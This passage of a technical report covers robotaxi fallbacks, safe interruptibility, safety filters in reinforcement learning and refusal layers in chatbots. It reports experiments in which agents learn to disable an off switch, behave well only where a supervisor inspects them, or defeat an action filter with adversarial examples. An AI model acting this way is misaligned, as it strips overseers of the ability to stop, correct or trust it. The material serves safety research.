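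The new measure counts a system failure when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the automated system from driving reliably. This excludes many precautionary takeovers, but it may also exclude important ones. If a learned policy confidently chooses a dangerous action while every component works as designed, there may be no malfunction to report, even if the driver's intervention saves a life. The old reports included such interventions, but they were hard to find among the trivial ones. Stakeholders had argued for the new measure partly because they would no longer have to report routine events.

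### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A driverless Cruise car's fallback went badly wrong in San Francisco, even though investigators found no hardware or software failure. At about 9:29 p.m., the car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

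The times below, from Exponent's analysis and Koopman's reconstruction, count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time (s) | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She stepped into the crosswalk while the Cruise car was accelerating at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She left the Cruise car's lane, and the car had reached about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact |
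| −0.25 | The Cruise car began to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel slipped as her body resisted the movement |
| 5.8 | The software detected a mismatch in wheel speeds and began a final stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest |

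The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour and stopped with a wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculates that the car could have stopped in time if it had requested full braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. It concludes that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the collision, and that the car might not have either, even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman replies that a computer can react faster than a person, so it was physically possible to avoid her. He also criticises the car for speeding up while she was still crossing its lane because of a learned prediction that she would be gone when it arrived.

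Exponent is persuasive about human drivers, but its doubt about the car is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment for braking. Whether the software had time to brake is a separate question from whether anyone could reasonably expect it to brake for a collision in the next lane.

The cause of the dragging is less disputed. After the collision, the software could either make an emergency stop, which would keep the car where it was, or an "outermost lane stop", which would move it to the edge of the road before stopping. It chose the second because it misclassified the impact as a side collision.

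That mistake began with a wrong estimate of where the woman was. The software had tracked her only intermittently since the Nissan hit her, and the car's own body blocked much of the view near the bumper from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The collision detector relied on the inaccurate track, so it placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

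The dragging also depended on a map error. The car first stopped in the outermost lane, which already met the location requirement for the manoeuvre. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car still had to move. If the software had classified the collision correctly, or if the map had been correct, the car would apparently have stayed where it was.

The software had wrongly classified the collision as another car scraping its side, and pulling over was the programmed response. That would have been reasonable after a side scrape, with nobody under the car, because moving to the edge of the road would have reduced the risk of a second crash and cleared the lane. But a person was under the car, and every metre it moved could injure her further.

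Better perception would have helped, but the rule could also have allowed for errors. Let p be the probability that someone is trapped, D the extra harm from moving the car in that case, and B the harm from blocking the lane while someone checks. Waiting is better whenever

p × D > B

If moving with someone trapped under the car would be 10,000 times as harmful as a short obstruction, the car should wait unless the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 10,000. The chance was plainly much higher for the Cruise car, which had just braked for an object that its software treated as a possible pedestrian, and then hit it.

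The car began moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait for remote help, and should not move until it is clear where every pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone underneath. Even a ten-second wait would have given the staff a chance to intervene.

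Another fixed rule then limited the harm. The software didn't recognise that anyone was under the car, but the slipping wheel triggered a degraded mode that stopped the car. Without that rule, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A simple check can be useful when perception has failed, because it can work without identifying the cause of the problem. In this case, the final stop still came 7 seconds after the first.

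### When a whole fleet stops

Cruise had reasons to get its cars out of traffic quickly. In August 2023, the City & County of San Francisco complained in its slides *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that Cruise cars were stopping unexpectedly for minutes to hours. Koopman suggests that such criticism may have encouraged the company to automate the pullover, though he has no direct evidence. Two years later, Waymo's cars showed the danger of waiting for a person instead.

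On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came faster than staff could answer them. The cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

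The California State Assembly reports that the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, because Fortune (2025) put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds. Some accounts instead describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that stopped Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes.

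A precaution that works for one car, such as asking remote staff for help, can fail for a fleet because requests queue. Suppose the staff can answer 30 requests a minute. At 25 requests a minute, most cars wait briefly. At 40, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so a car that asks after an hour has 600 requests ahead of it and waits 20 minutes. On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times, so a small team can serve a large fleet, but a power cut gives all the cars the same problem at once. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

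The stopped cars can then create more work. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free one car before another could move. He offered three possible explanations for the jams: the cars had lost their wireless connection, they had rejected the advice they received, or Waymo had managed the requests badly. Waymo's account of a backlog best fits the third explanation, although having too few staff would also have caused a backlog.

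Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told city supervisors that it had improved its emergency procedures and its staffing for major incidents, but declined to say how many people it had added. Fewer requests to its assistants should mean shorter queues, but the cars now make more of these decisions alone, and some of the earlier requests may have prevented a bad crossing. Waymo could test this by counting how often its assistants used to tell a car not to go, but it has not published that figure.

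A bigger problem arises if the cars lose all contact with remote staff. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, though Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger who spent almost two hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes, much of it stationary on an elevated ring road. An automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause.

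Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a loss of communication was a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that a communication or software fault had triggered a "safe stop" mechanism across the fleet. If so, the cars blocked the city's roads even though each one carried out its fallback correctly. The company was still investigating the cause at the time, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

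Other shared conditions can stop many cars too. In November 2026, Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) that several cars had caused jams during a storm because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Each car may be right to refuse to drive into deep water, even if this causes a traffic jam. People can also trigger the fallback on purpose. In 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

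Zhu and Smith both object to fallbacks that leave a car in a live lane. Zhu argues that the Wuhan cars should have pulled over. Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to set a minimum standard, so that simply pausing in traffic would not qualify. He says a system that pauses where a human driver wouldn't should arguably count as Level 3, which relies on a person as the fallback, rather than Level 4, where the system handles the fallback itself.

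Their advice and Koopman's apply to different situations, though they seem to conflict. A car that has lost its connection without hitting anything should usually get out of the way, while a car that has just hit something should stay still until someone has checked around and under it. A single fallback can't cover both cases, and a car can select the wrong one, as Cruise's did. The safest default after any suspected collision is probably to wait, since collisions are rare enough that these waits alone would seldom overwhelm the remote staff.

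California's new rules deal more with the consequences of stranded cars than with the choice of fallback manoeuvre. Companies must describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, but the rules do not specify which manoeuvre to use. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that when officials close off an emergency area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

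The DMV can also now restrict where a company drives without suspending its whole permit. It barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, partly because cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). If a company makes its cars less hesitant in order to prevent traffic jams, it also has to make sure they stay out of such zones.

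The new reports on stuck cars must state how long a car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Remote assistants give advice without driving, so a car that waits half an hour for an answer and then continues by itself appears to fall outside the definition. In the December power cut, people had to retrieve cars in just over 60 cases, so most of the 1,593 long stops would probably not have appeared in the reports.

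## How training adapts to an override

Most of the policies described so far were fully trained before anyone added an override. An override that is active during training also affects what the policy learns, because the policy learns from the results of the executed actions, which may differ from the ones it proposed.

Suppose a delivery robot learns its routes in a building where an override stops it whenever someone steps in front of it. Training can lead to three different responses:

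- The robot may ignore the override. It picks the shortest route, even if that runs through a crowded corridor where it keeps having to stop.
- It may rely on the override. It drives straight at people, because the override has always stopped it in time.
- It may steer away from the override. It takes an empty corridor or, if it can, disables the override.

Taking the empty corridor is harmless and disabling the override is dangerous, but both raise the robot's reward for the same reason. A learning algorithm that finds one may therefore also find the other.

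### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

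Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't bias what it learns in the long run. It should eventually choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, however often people have interrupted it before. Such an agent has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, such as "stop moving":

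executed policy = θI(s) × interruption policy + (1 − θI(s)) × learned policy

I(s) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the state s warrants an interruption. The factor θ limits how often the interruption happens. It starts below 1 and rises towards 1 during training, because an agent that is always interrupted at the same place can never learn what lies beyond that place.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is safely interruptible under these conditions. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, needs a small change to become safely interruptible. They also constructed a safely interruptible version of an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Nobody could run such an agent, but the proof shows that even a learner of almost unlimited ability need not resist interruption. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized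 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together.

### How the learning update decides

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for that step towards a target. If the step earned reward r and led to state s′, the targets are

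Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action executed

Orseau and Armstrong show why this matters with a two-state example, described here as two rooms. In room 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to room 2 for a reward of 1. In room 2, it earns 1 for every step it stays. With γ = 0.5, staying in room 1 forever is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8, and moving to room 2 is worth 2.

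Now suppose that at each step in room 2, an override has a 50% chance of sending the agent back to room 1 with no reward. Always heading for room 2 is then worth only 1.6. Sarsa's estimates include these forced moves, so it learns to stay in room 1. Q-learning records each forced move as the action "go back", so its estimate for "stay in room 2" does not change. Its target uses the value of the best action in room 2, so Q-learning keeps heading there as if the override did not exist.

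Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to almost any override. The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the reward function and γ. Langlois and Everitt's Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds one more function:

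P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s when the policy is π

Without an override, P_A is the policy's own probability π(a | s). An override that removes unsafe options sets P_A to zero for those options and scales it up for the rest. P_A can depend on the whole policy, not just its action in the current state, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a policy before letting it act.

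They compared four algorithms. Virtual Sarsa uses the same target as Orseau and Armstrong's corrected version of Sarsa, in which a′ is an action drawn from the policy, whether or not the override would have allowed it. Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and move towards those with the highest total reward.

| Algorithm | What it learns from | Response to the override |
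|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Value of the best next action | Ignores it |
| Virtual Sarsa | Value of the policy's own next action | Ignores it |
| Empirical Sarsa | Value of the executed next action | Allows for it in future steps but not in the current one |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward of whole runs | Allows for it fully |

The convergence proofs for the first three algorithms require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often during training. Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable solution to converge to.

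The difference depends on the value used in the update. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, had instead attributed it to whether an algorithm learns off-policy, from actions that another policy may have chosen, or on-policy, from actions its own policy chose. That explanation fits Q-learning, which is off-policy, and ordinary Sarsa, which is on-policy, but not virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy and ignores the override as Q-learning does.

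### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt trained the four algorithms on two of these environments. In the first, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and a supervisor may stop it. The agent can prevent this by first going to a button that disables the off switch. In the second, which they ran on a smaller grid than the original, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards many of the agent's moves are random, which makes the goal harder to reach. A well-behaved agent leaves both the button and the whisky alone.

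| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Every algorithm gets one environment right and the other wrong. In both environments, the agent's chosen action is replaced with another, and a supervisor's command is mathematically the same as an unintended action caused by whisky. An algorithm that ignores these replacements leaves the off switch alone but fails to account for the whisky's effects. If it does account for replaced actions, it avoids the whisky but also disables the switch. Virtual Sarsa's result is less clear than it appears in the table, because individual runs switched between the two strategies in the off-switch test.

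The designer can get both the whisky and the off switch right by changing what the algorithm records. If the agent proposes "left" while drunk and stumbles right, the algorithm can record that "left" led to the square on the right. Q-learning then treats the stumble as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. For the off switch, the algorithm should record the executed action, so that Q-learning ignores the interruption. The designer must therefore decide in advance which interventions the agent should learn from. The method works only if the intervention depends on the proposed action and not on the rest of the policy.

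### Passing a supervisor's test

When the supervisor inspects the policy itself, an algorithm that takes the override into account can learn to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt built a test in which an agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

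The table shows what each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs, with the average reward that follows from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

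A policy that always completed the task would average 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

The test has only three states, and its designers built in the flaw. But Langlois and Everitt also cite an earlier experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent defeated a learned filter on its actions by learning to produce adversarial examples, inputs that fool a neural network. Language-model agents may also look for a way around a block, though not necessarily because they trained against it.

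Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's results show that evolution strategies, which belong to this family, are not safely interruptible in their ordinary form. *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups policy-gradient methods, another branch of the family, with Sarsa as algorithms that are not safely interruptible as they stand but can sometimes be made so with a simple change. Many robot policies learn by policy gradients, so engineers can't assume that an override won't affect what a policy learns just because it wouldn't affect what Q-learning learns.

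### Why unsafe proposals look harmless

The proofs that Q-learning ignores an override don't cover a strict safety filter, because they require training to try every action repeatedly and a strict filter never executes an unsafe one. The policy then gets no data about unsafe actions if the training record contains the executed action, and misleading data if it contains the proposed action.

In the first section's example, a filter limits a cart that is 1 metre from a wall to 0.5 metres per second. Whether the policy proposes 0.6, 1 or 10 metres per second, the cart moves at 0.5 and earns the same reward. The record therefore suggests that 10 metres per second is as good a choice as 0.5. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. With a filter that picks the closest safe action, all the unsafe proposals that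 lie straight out from a point on the boundary of the safe set lead to that point, so

Q(s, unsafe proposal) = Q(s, boundary action)

This matters most for actor-critic algorithms, which train two networks. The critic estimates Q, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts its actions in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. Beyond the boundary, the true Q stays constant as actions move further out, so it provides no gradient to move the actor back towards safe actions. Small errors in the critic may make its estimate rise as actions move outward, which would push the actor further from the boundary.

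Engineers can instead treat the filter as the last layer of the policy, so that training accounts for its effect directly. The problem remains, because above the cart's limit of 0.5, a small change in the proposed speed doesn't change the filter's output, so the derivative is exactly zero. On four simulated tasks, including balancing a pendulum and steering around obstacles, Markgraf and colleagues compared this design with one that treats the filter as part of the environment. With TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, several runs failed to converge when the filter was part of the policy. None failed when it was part of the environment, probably because a neural critic is never perfectly flat. With A2C, an algorithm whose critic rates only states, the two designs are mathematically identical.

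An override that removes unsafe options in advance can also prevent the policy from learning that they are unsafe. In the earlier example, the policy gave turning left the highest score, and the override removed that option. Training can then change the balance between going straight and turning right, but the agent never turns left there, so no bad result lowers the score for left. If someone switches the override off, left may still have the highest score.

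### Taking the filter away

There may be good reason to remove the filter from a team of robots after training. A filter for the whole team needs every robot's position and proposed action, and the number of pairs that could collide grows with the square of the team's size. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured a CBF filter for 20 robots in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. It took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, while a learned policy that ran separately on each robot took 0.6 milliseconds.

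In one experiment, simulated teams of three robots learned to cross an area with four obstacles, with an override filter on throughout training. Once the filter was removed, policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, reached all their goals but collided in 98.3% of test episodes.

Gadipudi and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together. They replaced SAC with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from executed actions, and they used filter distillation, in which the policy learns to copy the filter. At each distillation update, the computer generates states in which robots are close to an obstacle, a wall or each other and getting closer. A simple controller proposes an action that would move the robot towards its goal, the filter corrects it, and the policy trains to output the corrected action. No robot has to come close to crashing, and nobody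 has to record the examples, unlike the varied demonstrations that helped robot arms.

The table gives results without the filter, over 300 episodes per test. "Goals" is the percentage of robots that reached their goals. The policies had never trained with 16 robots.

| Training method | 3 robots: collisions (%) | 3 robots: goals (%) | 16 robots: collisions (%) | 16 robots: goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
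| SAC | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| IQL | 8.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| SAC and distillation | 0.0 | 95.4 | 13.0 | 99.6 |
| IQL and distillation | 0.0 | 93.4 | 7.0 | 99.6 |
| Distillation only | 0.0 | 93.2 | 2.0 | 92.6 |

Switching from SAC to IQL cut the collision rate from 98.3% to 8.0% on the training scenes, which fits the action-aliasing explanation, although the two algorithms differ in other ways too. But with IQL alone, teams of 16 robots still collided in every episode. The filter had kept the team out of near-collisions during training, so the policy had no examples of how to get out of one. Distillation supplied those examples and eliminated collisions on the training scenes with either algorithm. The distilled policy missed a few goals, but even with its filter on, the team reached only 95% of its goals in these scenes.

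The result also depended on what each robot could observe. The policies in the table sensed only nearby robots and obstacles. Policies that received the positions of all robots and obstacles still collided in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles, because they cut corners where two obstacles left a narrow gap. On real hardware, teams of three to five small drones flew without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

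Gadipudi and colleagues also proved a bound on how far an imperfect copy of the filter can stray. Let h be a robot's safety margin, as before, and take the barrier condition with α(h) = αh. Let ν be the amount by which the policy's action breaks that condition. Over a time step of length Δt, the margin then satisfies

next h ≥ (1 − αΔt)h − νΔt

If ν never exceeds a limit ν_max, h never falls below −ν_max/α, however long the run. For example, with α = 2 per second and ν_max = 0.1 metres per second, a robot can cross its safety line by at most 5 centimetres, which is harmless if the line is 10 centimetres from the obstacle. Small errors therefore don't build up as they can in ordinary imitation. The bound holds only if the policy stays within the limit in every state it reaches, including states unlike any the computer made up. It also assumes that robots can change velocity instantly. For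 robots with momentum, like those in the table, an extra term can use up most of the margin, so the evidence that they are safe is the measured collision rate.

### Reliance doesn't always form

An earlier study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), found that some policies relied on a filter and others did not. The researchers trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations, and tested them with and without the filter. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions.

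The largest drop highlighted was in two-dimensional docking. Policies trained with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and a filter that switched to a backup controller docked in 92% of tests with the filter and 34% without it. On the pendulum, success was 100% with or without the filter. Even within one configuration, some agents came to rely on the filter and others did not, though only their random seeds differed. An engineer therefore can't tell from the training method alone whether a policy relies on its filter, and has to test it without the filter, preferably in simulation.

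Hamilton and colleagues found more reliance on the override with PPO, which is on-policy, than with SAC, which is off-policy. But Gadipudi and colleagues' 98.3% figure came from SAC, so using an off-policy algorithm does not prevent this reliance.

The success rate can also mislead. PPO policies trained with another filter docked about as often without it (83%) as with it (85%), but without it they broke the speed limits in an average of 155 out of 230 time steps. Policies that had never trained with a filter broke the limits in 132 out of 261 steps. Neither group had been penalized for speeding. Much of the speeding therefore came from a reward that ignored the limits, and the filter had hidden this during training. Gadipudi and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a policy trained without a filter, so it can't show how much of the 98.3% the filter caused.

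Hamilton and colleagues also tried putting the executed action in PPO's training record. This did badly in almost all their PPO experiments, and in one docking test no policy ever docked. They suggest that the corrections kept the agents from exploring. PPO's update also assumes that the current policy chose the recorded actions, which isn't true of corrected ones. IQL doesn't assume this, which may be why the same idea worked for Gadipudi and colleagues.

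How quickly the override is removed also matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on six grid worlds where the agent couldn't see everything. One task was escaping from a faster robot with a limited field of view. The override, called a shield, removed unsafe options before the agent chose. In some runs, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, then either switched off at once or faded out by gradually lowering its probability of acting from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six worlds.

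| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

While the shield fades, an unsafe choice occasionally goes through and receives a large negative reward, so the agent learns the penalty for choices the shield used to block. Some of the low violation count during learning reflects the protection that remained, but the drop from 502 to 5 afterwards suggests that the agents had learned to avoid most unsafe choices themselves. Even removing the shield suddenly left half as many violations as training without one. Fading requires some real violations, so it suits a simulator, or a robot whose mistakes do little harm, better than a car on a public road.

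### When training with a filter costs nothing

If the filter is never removed, a policy that relies on it may do no worse than any other safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that a policy trained and used with the same ideal filter can earn as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules. This contradicts a common belief that filtering necessarily limits what a policy can achieve.

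Every policy behind an ideal filter executes only safe actions, so it can't earn more reward than the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves alone, so it earns as much with the filter as without it. The highest reward possible with the filter is therefore the best safe policy's reward. If training comes within ε of that maximum, the policy and filter together earn within ε of what the best safe policy earns.

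The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The filter corrects every action that could take the machine out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever.
- The filter leaves every other action unchanged.
- Every training run starts inside that set.
- The machine, its surroundings, the reward and the filter follow the same rules throughout, and the filter stays on after training.
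- The learning algorithm gets close to the best policy.

The theorem is compatible with Gadipudi and colleagues' result because it guarantees good results only with the filter on and places no limit on how dangerous the policy's proposals may be. Its last condition is also hard to meet, because aliasing can leave an actor-critic algorithm stuck below the best achievable reward, even though it doesn't change what that reward is.

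Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle a point without hitting anything. One filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether each state was safe. The other simulated each proposed action to check that the car could still come to a safe stop. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained by two standard methods without a filter. The simulating filter allowed no violations, while the neural one allowed some, but fewer than occurred without a filter. The experiment therefore supports the claim about performance even for an imperfect filter, but the safety guarantee held only for the filter that checked each action against a known safe stop.

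Many filters tested in 2026 fall short of the first two conditions. Agarwal's filter still allowed collisions in about a quarter of runs, the *TAIL-Safe* filter relies on a learned score that can be wrong, and two of the filters Kim and colleagues tested were too strict. A policy behind a filter that is too strict can do no better than the filter allows, which may be much worse than the best safe behaviour.

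Relying on a filter that misses some dangers is risky even if nobody removes the filter. Suppose a filter misses 1% of unsafe proposals. If a policy makes one unsafe proposal per hour, one gets past the filter every 100 hours on average. If training with the filter has hidden the consequences of unsafe proposals, the policy might make 100 per hour, and one would get through every hour on average. The real rate could be worse, because the misses may not be random. If the actions that slip through earn more reward, training will favour them, much as the agent in Saunders and colleagues' experiment learned to defeat its filter.

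### Penalties for triggering the filter

A common remedy for reliance is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter has to act. Markgraf and colleagues use the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions:

training reward = reward − w × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

For the cart limited to 0.5 metres per second, with w = 1, the penalty is 0.01 for proposing 0.6, 0.25 for proposing 1 and about 90 for proposing 10. Because these proposals now receive different penalties, the critic's estimate slopes back towards safe speeds.

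In Markgraf and colleagues' tests with A2C, the penalty clearly improved results on the pendulum and on balancing a quadrotor, where the safest position is also the goal. It made results slightly worse on the navigation task, because the best route runs close to the obstacles and a policy that keeps its distance to avoid penalties takes longer. The weight w also has to be chosen carefully, since large values made TD3 perform much worse on the pendulum.

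Hamilton and colleagues found similar trade-offs. In three-dimensional docking with PPO, a small penalty each time the filter intervened raised success without the filter from 44% to 92%. In two dimensions, the penalty raised success without the filter only from 34% to 46%, and lowered success with the filter from 92% to 73%. Some policies had broken the speed limits in 155 steps per run. A penalty reduced that to about one step, but docking took three times as long.

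When several robots share a small space, a penalty can discourage them from completing their task. Gadipudi and colleagues compared their method with CBF-RL, which trains with the filter on and changes the reward to penalise both interventions and movement towards danger. In the scenes where plain SAC collided in 98.3% of episodes after the filter was removed, CBF-RL collided in 44.0%. But only 11.4% of its robots reached their goals, compared with all of them under plain SAC. Every route across the area passed close to something, so the penalty discouraged the robots from crossing.

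Penalties are also riskier for some overrides than for others. A cart can't change its distance from the wall except by moving, so the only way to avoid the penalty is to propose safer speeds. An agent that can reach its own off switch, or influence the supervisor who judges it, can avoid a penalty without acting more safely. In the off-switch test, some agents learned to disable the switch even without a penalty, because being stopped reduced their reward. Adding a penalty for each interruption would strengthen that incentive.

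## Refusal layers that cut off a language model

When a chatbot declines a request, either the model has learned to refuse or a separate program has stopped the model. A learned refusal is part of the model's policy, because training has made a sentence such as "I can't help with that" the likely continuation of certain requests. If a separate program stops the model, the refusal is an override, and the model may have been about to give a good answer.

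Users often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate layer cut it off. Developers who build on Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, can tell from the form the refusal takes. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three forms: a refusal the model wrote looks like any other reply, a classifier's refusal carries a special stop code, and a request that fails an input or copyright check returns an error.

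### One question, several layers

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how snake venom led to a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts that scientists developed the drug, captopril, by isolating toxic components of venom that make blood pressure crash. The question is harmless, but a filter that looks for toxins could easily react to it. The table shows what each kind of layer might do. Language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time.

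| Layer | What happens | What the conversation then contains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model writes a refusal, perhaps with a reason | The question and the refusal |
| Input classifier | A program scores the question and blocks it before the model writes anything | The question and an empty reply |
| Output classifier | A program scores the answer as it appears and cuts it off | The question and part of an answer |
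| Fixed word rule | A program finds a listed word, such as "venom", in the question or the answer | The question, with an empty or partial reply |
| Token masking | A program removes forbidden tokens from the model's options before each choice | The question and a complete answer, with no sign of the change |
| Routing | A different model answers | The question and the other model's answer |

The model rereads the conversation before every reply, so whatever stays in it can affect later replies. The classifiers may reread it too, so a question that set off a filter once can set it off again.

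### After a cut in mid-answer

Suppose the output classifier stops the answer after two paragraphs, which the student has already read. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat such text as incomplete and discard it. This is sensible even if every sentence is harmless, because an answer that opens with a common mistake in order to correct it may stop before the correction.

Discarding the partial answer isn't enough, because the question is still in the conversation. Anthropic warns that continuing without a reset leads to more refusals, much as the cart's controller keeps outputting a step past its limit. The developer has to remove or rephrase the turn that set off the classifier, or clear the whole history. Clearing the history is simplest, but it also deletes everything useful that the student had discussed before.

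Developers can instead have a second Claude model take over. It continues from the partial text if the answer was streaming to the screen, and otherwise starts again without seeing that text. Only written text can carry over, so the first model's private reasoning and any unfinished tool use are lost, which matters most for agents in the middle of a task.

A model that continues another model's half-written answer is like a robot arm that resumes its plan after a filter has moved it. The model might repeat a point or contradict the plan given in the first two paragraphs. The documentation doesn't measure how often this happens. Starting the answer again avoids the problem but makes the reader wait.

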